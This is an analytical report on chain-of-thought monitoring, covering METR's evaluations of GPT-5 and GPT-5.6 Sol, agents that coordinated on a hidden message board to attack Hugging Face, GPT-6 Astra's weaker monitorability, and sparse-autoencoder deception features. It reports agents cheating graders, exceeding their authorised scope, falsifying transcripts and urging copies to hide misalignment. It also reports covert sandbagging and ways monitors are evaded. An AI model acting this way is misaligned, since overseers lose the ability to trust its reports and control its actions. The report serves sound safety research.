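In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release to judge whether it, or models soon after it, could cause a catastrophic loss of control. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring only if the model was trying, so METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and also found many cases of cheating.

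The cheating is some evidence against deliberate underperformance, because a model that cheats to pass a task isn't trying to fail it. But a model could try hard on most tasks and hold back on the few that measure something dangerous. The cheating cases also don't show what share of deliberate underperformance the reviewer would catch, because failing on purpose may take less written planning than cheating. A believable failure on a software task that takes hours probably needs more planning, though, than a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test.

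METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results weren't misleading. Outside evaluators need this kind of information because they can't tell from a trace whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training.

Sato, of METR, said in a forum comment that the published evaluation left out some details and exact wording of the checklist, along with some longer extracts from the traces, but that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. In the licensing statements that Li and colleagues propose, the link between the model's computation and its trace would count as assumed, because it depends partly on the developer's word. The traces therefore support METR's conclusion that underperformance was unlikely, but they don't rule it out. METR expected that extending the approach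 to more capable models would take considerable work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the value of visible misbehaviour

METR (2026) again had access to raw reasoning traces when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't use them in the same way. In its report of 26 June, METR explained that it focused on testing capability rather than alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on an absence of suspicious reasoning.

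Sol cheated so often that METR did not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate. Missing cheating therefore affects a reviewer's estimate of the model's capability as well as their judgement of its character.

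METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, for monitoring its internal deployments and for sharing the incidents it found. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

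A fall in detected cheating may not be evidence that a model cheats less. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new round of training is equally likely to have cured a model of cheating or to have taught it to cheat without writing about it. Detected cheating would stop in either case, so seeing it stop leaves the odds even. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs separate evidence of what share of cheating the monitor catches, for instance from cheating that leaves traces in the files. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish that a model isn't just evading the monitors, because this takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

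METR's reassurance is weaker than its warning. Frequent detection of open misbehaviour is evidence of good recall only for that kind, and OpenAI's coding monitor did much worse on kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't mention. METR's praise was also about internal deployments, meaning models that OpenAI's staff use for their work, but the agents that took over an internal server on the day METR published its report were running in an OpenAI evaluation.

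### The attack and its investigators

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and agents broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

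Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the sceptic in the 2023 dialogue, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the main message board. Together, the two sets held about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

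To check for gaps in their transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, so the set included only a bit over 90% of that activity.

The team couldn't read so much text, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they found the excerpts hard to follow without their context and sometimes couldn't tell what part of a trace meant.

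### What the agents wrote about authorisation and motive

The traces contained plenty of evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, even though agents on the board were using hacked systems at the time.

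The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents quickly found a way to work out the expected answers. However, they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for information about the grader, including at Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

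The table lists METR's main findings about motive and concealment, with the reasons for caution that it gives.

| Finding | Basis | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it | AI labels for agents that joined in the busiest hour | The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail |
| 21 of the same 100 wanted to help other agents | Same labels, which could overlap | Same |
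| At least 20% wanted to tamper with their transcripts | AI search of all transcripts | Looser criteria gave about 50% |
| About 7% falsified some recorded actions or results | AI search, which found 96 transcripts | The search missed several known cases |
| Three to six considered alerting a human, and none did so | AI search, which returned ten hits | Some hits were false, and the number of misses is unknown |
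| Reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak | AI searches of all transcripts | A few much clearer cases could have escaped notice |

The falsified records matter to anyone who would rather monitor actions than reasoning, because in this incident the reasoning could expose a deception that had made the record of actions unreliable. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but they changed the transcripts that investigators later read. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, so the two accounts may refer to different records. METR saw no comparable interest among the agents in altering their chain of thought. It wasn't sure why, but suggested that they may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it.

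Traces from months earlier also contained relevant evidence. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the attack. In one of these training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and their unauthorised communication became more serious. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards.

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty excerpts of raw reasoning and had it paraphrase the others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes a removal. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's own report contains almost no reasoning in the models' words.

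### Who was reading in time

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged network activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July a server failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the message board mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after another security alert.

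The June and July alerts came from signs such as network traffic, a server failure and unusual account activity, not from a model reading traces. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research workloads such as ExploitGym. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

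That estimate is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident and doesn't give a false-alarm rate with it. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did in June.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (August 2026), Küsters argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one run is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. Scale does make false alarms a problem. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand produces 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless runs, and staff who have to clear them may start to dismiss real ones. But the July attack doesn't show that monitoring fails at this scale, because OpenAI's current monitoring system wasn't running on the agents involved.

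### What a clean trace would have meant

A reasoning trace that didn't mention the board, Hugging Face or cheating would have been weak evidence that an agent was harmless, partly because nobody measured how often participants' traces left out all three. OpenAI selected the transcripts because they contained signs of the intrusion or of the board, and the investigators studied reasoning, actions and messages together. To measure recall, they would have needed a monitor to judge participants from their reasoning alone, and they would have had to test it on agents that didn't take part to measure false alarms.

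Another reason is that an agent can behave well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Before then, an agent's trace could have contained nothing about attacking another company even if the agent was ready to do so. A clean trace might rule out dangerous behaviour in that part of the run, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe.

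The choice of tasks strongly affects how often the opportunity arises. By OpenAI's figures, 93 of 198 unsolved tasks came up on the board, compared with 7 of 700 solved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. An evaluator who used only short, solvable tasks might therefore have seen very little of this behaviour in the same model.

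How often a model compromises systems outside its task also depends on the software around it. OpenAI built a new test of this behaviour, which it later used on GPT-6 Astra. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from OpenAI's public coding product reduced the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. A clean record in that product would therefore be little evidence of how the same model behaves in a research environment.

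In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a commenter worries that harmful coordination between agents may not be obvious from any one transcript. For example, one agent might improve a file-sharing tool and another might test a login, without either mentioning the group's plan in its reasoning trace. The agents in July often did mention the group's plan, but a monitor that judges each run separately would miss a plan whose parts all look innocent.

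The reader of a trace can also miss what it contains. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another copy of Sol to review the case, and that copy suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol lied in some of its analysis, although METR found no example.

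This uncertainty affects one of the most reassuring findings, that agents hardly ever tried to hide from humans. OpenAI's researchers were also running monitors for severe deception and told METR that they had found nothing notable so far. Because the agents wrote so freely about cheating the grader, it seems unlikely that many were also concealing a plan against human overseers. But a few could have been, and it isn't known how much of that kind of reasoning either search would have caught.

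### Coverage as a condition of ruling out

Recall figures usually assume that the monitor reads every transcript of interest. To drop this assumption, let c be the share of harmful runs that the monitor reads, r its recall on those runs, and a the share of correct alarms that staff treat as real. If these shares are independent, the chance that a harmful run leads to a response is

d = c × r × a

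With no false alarms, the absence of a response multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − d. The table shows the effect of coverage for a monitor with 99% recall whose alarms always lead to a response. The chance of harm before monitoring is 10%.

| Share of harmful runs that the monitor reads | Odds of harm fall by a factor of | Chance of harm if there is no response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.11% |
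| 90% | 9.2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% |

A company loses most of the benefit of an excellent monitor if it leaves a tenth of the harmful runs unmonitored. Ignoring correct warnings has the same effect, so a company that monitors every run but ignores half of the correct warnings is no better off than one that monitors half of its runs and acts on every warning.

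Coverage, c, is the share of harmful runs that are monitored, which nobody can observe directly. A company could monitor 95% of all its runs and still have a c of zero if the harm occurs only in the other 5%. OpenAI was close to this position in July, because it had concentrated its trace monitoring on coding work and the attack came from an evaluation. The problem would be worse with a model that could detect which runs were monitored and misbehaved in the others.

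OpenAI says it aims to monitor reasoning in all workloads where a model is connected to tools. By late August, it had extended its monitors to reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models. In a post published with the technical report, OpenAI said it was devoting significantly more computing power to this monitoring. The system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, and the most severe alerts summon someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

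If OpenAI achieves this, c should be close to 1 for agents that use tools, and the value of a clean result will depend mainly on recall and on how staff handle alarms. That could be a large improvement for familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but even with complete coverage, a monitor would still have weak recall for unfamiliar kinds. The goal also doesn't cover models working without tools, which can still give biased advice or deliberately fail a written test.

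## GPT-6 Astra: a released model whose reasoning became harder to monitor

A monitor that reads every reasoning trace can still fail if the model can control what its trace reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI had evidence that models could barely do this. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was much better at controlling its trace, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

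### Controllability in March 2026

Controllability is a reasoning model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measures it with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it.

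The instructions are harmless stand-ins for hiding a plan. A model that can't keep a given word out of its trace probably can't keep a plan out either. A better test would use a model that had developed a bad goal by itself and wanted to hide it, but OpenAI had no such model and acknowledged that its substitute might overestimate or underestimate the real ability to hide a goal.

The trends were also encouraging. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it dropped more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that a monitor was reading their traces raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, so it promised to report them for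 future models as an early warning.

In a talk a few months earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025), who co-wrote the study, gave two reasons why monitoring works. One is low controllability, and the other is that models need to write out difficult reasoning. Astra's results weaken both reasons.

### Shorter traces and more control over them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares controllability at equal trace lengths, because short traces are easier to control. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In its own test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, with much less control over longer stretches of reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question.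 It wrote about sunlight in a quiet room and then answered correctly.

OpenAI also ran its suite of monitorability tests without asking Astra to hide anything, and used Sol as the monitor. The monitor's average score across the tests was lower for Astra's traces than for Sol's at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer traces. It was also lower for Astra at most lengths when the monitor had the models' actions and outputs as well as their traces. With only actions and outputs, the monitor scored higher on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often cited the hint they relied on, and partly a result of the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

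Most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter traces. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often produced an empty or nearly empty trace. On three tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A developer could therefore recover some of it by making the model reason for longer, at extra cost.

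On two other tests, the gap remained even for long traces. One was the health test that included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The guess shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to the guess. As in the thyroid study, the trace contained little evidence the monitor could use.

OpenAI also tested how telling Astra about a monitor affects detection. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a planted target outside its assigned task, because Astra rarely attacked it without being told to. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor given only the reasoning trace caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of them, although the message didn't ask Astra to evade it. Astra wrote far fewer reasoning tokens, and some successful attacks at the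 highest effort levels had no written reasoning. A monitor that was also given Astra's actions still caught every attack.

That matters in deployment, where a model may have good reason to expect monitoring. The LessWrong commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that later models will assume someone is always reading their traces, because monitoring is now widely discussed in the text they learn from. If so, a test that doesn't mention the monitor could overestimate the monitor's recall in deployment.

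### Recall when Astra tries to avoid detection

In other tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and avoid detection, then measured how often monitors caught them. To test deliberate underperformance, it used 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, and 50 software tasks from an internal benchmark. A wrong WMDP answer counted as deliberate if the model had answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. Some of these wrong answers could have been ordinary mistakes, but the trace monitor caught nearly all of Sol's, so such mistakes can't explain much of the difference between the models.

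The table gives recall and the most by which a clean result could lower the odds of the behaviour, assuming no false alarms.

| Test | What the monitor saw | Recall for Sol | Recall for Astra | Odds for Astra fall by a factor of at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on WMDP | Trace | Nearly 100% | Below 11% | 1.12 |
| Underperforming on software tasks | Trace | Sol didn't underperform | 0% | 1 |
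| Underperforming on WMDP, OpenAI's own first-layer monitor | Trace, actions and output | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | About 1 |
| Underperforming on software tasks, OpenAI's own first-layer monitor | Trace, actions and output | Sol didn't underperform | 2.1% | 1.02 |

If a monitor has 11% recall, a developer who initially saw a 10% chance of underperformance would still see a 9% chance after the monitor flagged nothing. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The third row shows a weakness that predates Astra, since the general monitor had almost no recall for either model on WMDP, even when nobody asked the model to avoid detection. A monitor that looked specifically for underperformance did far better on Sol.

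Monitors detected sabotage much more reliably, because it involves actions. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks with a hidden instruction to sabotage a copy of the company's own services. Astra often got past a monitor that saw only the trace, especially at low reasoning effort and with step-by-step guidance. It almost never succeeded against a sensitive monitor that saw the whole transcript. The production system was less strict, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that would summon the security team.

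Astra could also affect measurements of its monitorability. When OpenAI told it to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but instructions to be more monitorable didn't help the monitor catch more. A low score may therefore be more trustworthy than a high one, because a model could in principle behave more openly during the test than elsewhere.

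### Reasoning that Astra couldn't hide

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide long reasoning in text that seems to be about something else (steganography). Astra had to solve a maths problem secretly while working on a software task. OpenAI chose problems for which Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that checked the whole transcript for unrelated maths detected it every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

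This supports the hypothesis that monitoring works for harms that need long, dedicated planning. But the monitor knew what kind of side task to look for, and maths is hard to disguise. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that a trace can be useful to a plot without revealing it, like a revolutionary's notebook that the secret police can read but that contains only train times and the price of eggs. Written reasoning could help with the innocent parts of a harmful task, as long as the model can handle the incriminating part in its activations.

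Astra can do more reasoning than Sol without writing it down. AISI measured the difficulty of competition maths problems by how long they take to solve, then estimated the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. But if the estimate is roughly right, Astra doesn't need written reasoning for many tasks where Sol would have needed it.

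AISI tested abilities that could help a model avoid monitoring, but it didn't measure whether Astra avoids monitors in practice. It also found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, though people could generally understand it. Outsiders who rely on OpenAI's summaries instead of raw traces can have less to monitor, because up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

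### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI reported the decline in its *Safety overview* (2026) but argued that Astra was still safe enough to release. It said that the findings came largely from adversarial tests, that it had seen no steganography, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol. It described alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

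Recall was lowest in tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, but it also declined on the standard suite, which gives no such instruction. The claim about adversarial tests is therefore only partly right. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only the tests that asked for evasion.

Astra behaved much better than Sol in tests. On a computer-use benchmark designed to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases and Sol in 22.0%. In the honeypot test, when the models weren't instructed to attack, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face attack, using some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, and says it didn't train Astra on similar honeypots. Both results are based on what the models did, so shorter reasoning traces can't explain the difference.

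Another result depends more on the chain of thought, which OpenAI used to judge misbehaviour. OpenAI had both models redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would still have produced these counts by catching, for example, 90% of Sol's cases and 42% of Astra's. Astra probably did misbehave less often than Sol, since it improved in other tests, but the halving of flags doesn't show that severe misbehaviour also halved.

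### Whether good behaviour can replace a readable trace

Better behaviour could in principle compensate for a weaker monitor. Suppose an older model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous tendency, and passing a screen with 90% recall lowers that chance to 1.1%. If recall for the newer model is only 11%, its chance before screening must be about 1.2% for a clean result to leave the same 1.1%. The evidence for that eightfold reduction, from 10% to 1.2%, would have to come from behavioural tests alone.

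How far they can do so depends on whether good behaviour in one test carries over to others, and the evidence on this is poor. AISI placed the models in simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed an attack on third-party software in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's honeypot test also offered a forbidden way around a hard cyber problem, but there Sol took it more often than Astra. A developer who had seen only the honeypot result would have wrongly expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's scenario.

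The wording of the task strongly affected how often Astra attacked out-of-scope targets. In the version described in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra always discussed the scope in its traces but still often went beyond it. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, though it is unclear whether this influenced its actions. The figures may therefore overstate how often it would attack real targets.

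A model can also look better than it is if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest effort level, half of Astra's traces mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

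Evaluators detect this kind of awareness by reading the trace. If a model reveals less of its reasoning, they are less able to tell whether it behaved properly for its own reasons or because it expected a grader. OpenAI tried to correct for awareness in its coding simulation by dropping tasks where either model mentioned a test in its trace, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This correction can't remove tasks where a model recognised the test but didn't write about it.

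Good behaviour is therefore at best a partial substitute for a readable trace. It is more convincing for visible actions in situations like those tested. It helps very little with deliberate underperformance, because the underperformance itself makes the test results look reassuring. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

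### Recurrent depth

Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. A looped one sends the activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it an effective depth of 44 layers without additional weights.

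*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the controversy, illustrates a partial loop with a four-layer model. If activations go through layers 2 and 3 three times, the path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The token gets eight layers of processing, and none of the intermediate results appear as text. "Neuralese" is a more extreme design, in which a model reasons at length by passing activations from step to step without turning them into words.

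OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* notes that he neither denied the use of recurrent depth nor gave details. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

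Without recurrent depth, a late layer's result can return to an earlier layer only as a written token, which forces long serial reasoning into the text. Recurrent depth weakens this constraint because a looped model can send the result back directly. If the number of loops is small and fixed, long serial reasoning still has to go through the text, because the model can do only limited processing before it has to write. Doubling the depth by looping is then no worse for monitoring than doubling the number of layers. With no limit on the loops, however, a model could plan indefinitely without writing anything down.

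Developers can also extend the reasoning a looped model does in its activations by adding loops, without adding weights. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, fears that OpenAI could massively increase the number of loops if it pursued the technique. But each loop uses computing power that could have gone towards more written reasoning. *The Specter Of Neuralese* also argues that models learn to reason in words partly from human writing, which offers no examples of reasoning in activations. A company could overcome both obstacles, which are matters of computing cost and training method.

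Some critics became less worried after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the report "very bad if true", then welcomed the news that the increase in depth seemed minor. Several of the experts Kahn describes worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much looping contributed to Astra's decline in monitorability. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, which it found correlates with the ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace. Pachocki's comparison doesn't settle this, because it gives the depth relative to GPT-4, not the change from Sol to Astra.

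*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability probably doesn't fully explain the decline in monitorability. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, and controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas the March study had found that such training reduced it. The commentary suggests that training may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning traces. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't grade the traces directly to any significant extent, but indirect pressure remains possible. If capability is the whole explanation, the outlook for monitoring is worse, because every developer will face the same decline as its models improve.

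### Norms for keeping traces readable

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, had already recommended four norms in January 2026 (*Issue Brief*, 2026). It asked developers to publish monitorability evaluations, to avoid training reasoning traces to look nice, to let monitorability scores guide their choices of algorithms, data and architecture, and to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.

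OpenAI followed the recommendation to publish its results, and the brief may not have ruled out the model's architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The actual norm is much weaker than a red line, because it applies "all else equal" and the Frontier Model Forum says other considerations may override its recommendations. It also sets no maximum depth, so a company can add a little more looping with each model without clearly breaking it.

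Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability and that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted companies to agree on shared bounds for monitorability, so that none of them gains by giving it up. Pachocki (2026), also at OpenAI, acknowledged in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

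OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it or how close Astra already is. OpenAI is also studying alternatives to reading traces, including monitors that work on a model's activations.

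## The feature dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and what they leave out

A monitor that works on activations doesn't depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Sparse autoencoders are the most ambitious tool of this kind, because they are meant to turn activations into a list of concepts that nobody has to name beforehand. Before 2024, researchers had mostly trained them on small models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) presented feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al.) did the same for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the papers contain unusually direct evidence of what a very large dictionary misses.

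### Millions of features, many of them dead

Both teams took activations from a single place in the network. The Claude team chose the halfway point, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and the GPT-4 team chose a point five-sixths of the way through. After training, both counted a feature as dead if it was never active in 10 million tokens. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

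| Dictionary | Features | Share that were dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary had fewer working features than the GPT-4 one, although it was twice the size. Some "dead" features may only be rare, since a feature that is active on average once in 50 million tokens has about an 80% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million.

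On an average token, fewer than 300 of Claude 3 Sonnet's features were active. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### Features for deception, and what steering proves

Templeton and colleagues found features that seemed relevant to safety, including ones for security holes in code, backdoors, manipulation, secrecy, sycophantic praise and developing biological weapons. The features related to power-seeking included ones for treacherous turns and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

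Each feature's label describes the text that activates it most strongly. For the "treacherous turns" feature, that text included a complaint about companies that win over their users and then introduce advertising. For the "biding one's time" feature, it was mostly dialogue about revenge. Activity in either feature is a sign that the text concerns betrayal, not that the model is planning it. The researchers distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Claude questions about itself, features for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts became active, probably because these themes are common in stories about AI.

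The team steered the model to test whether it uses what the labels describe. They split each activation x into the reconstruction x̂ and the residual, set one feature in x̂ to a chosen value, added the unchanged residual back and let the model continue. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its own maximum made Claude write code with a buffer overflow. Steering with a feature for scam emails could make it write a scam email despite its safety training.

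These impressive results make it hard to dismiss the features as mere patterns in text. But interesting effects usually required setting features to values outside the range the researchers had observed in ordinary text. Steering also shows only that forcing a feature on can produce a behaviour. To rule the behaviour out, an auditor needs to know that it never happens while the feature is inactive, which steering can't establish.

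In one small experiment, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Without any steering, Claude claimed that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. The researchers found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they set the feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. An auditor who had searched the feature labels for "deception" could easily have missed this feature.

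The features that affect an answer may also rank low by strength of activity. In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effect. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it suggests that looking at the most active features on a token is a poor way to find out what the model is doing.

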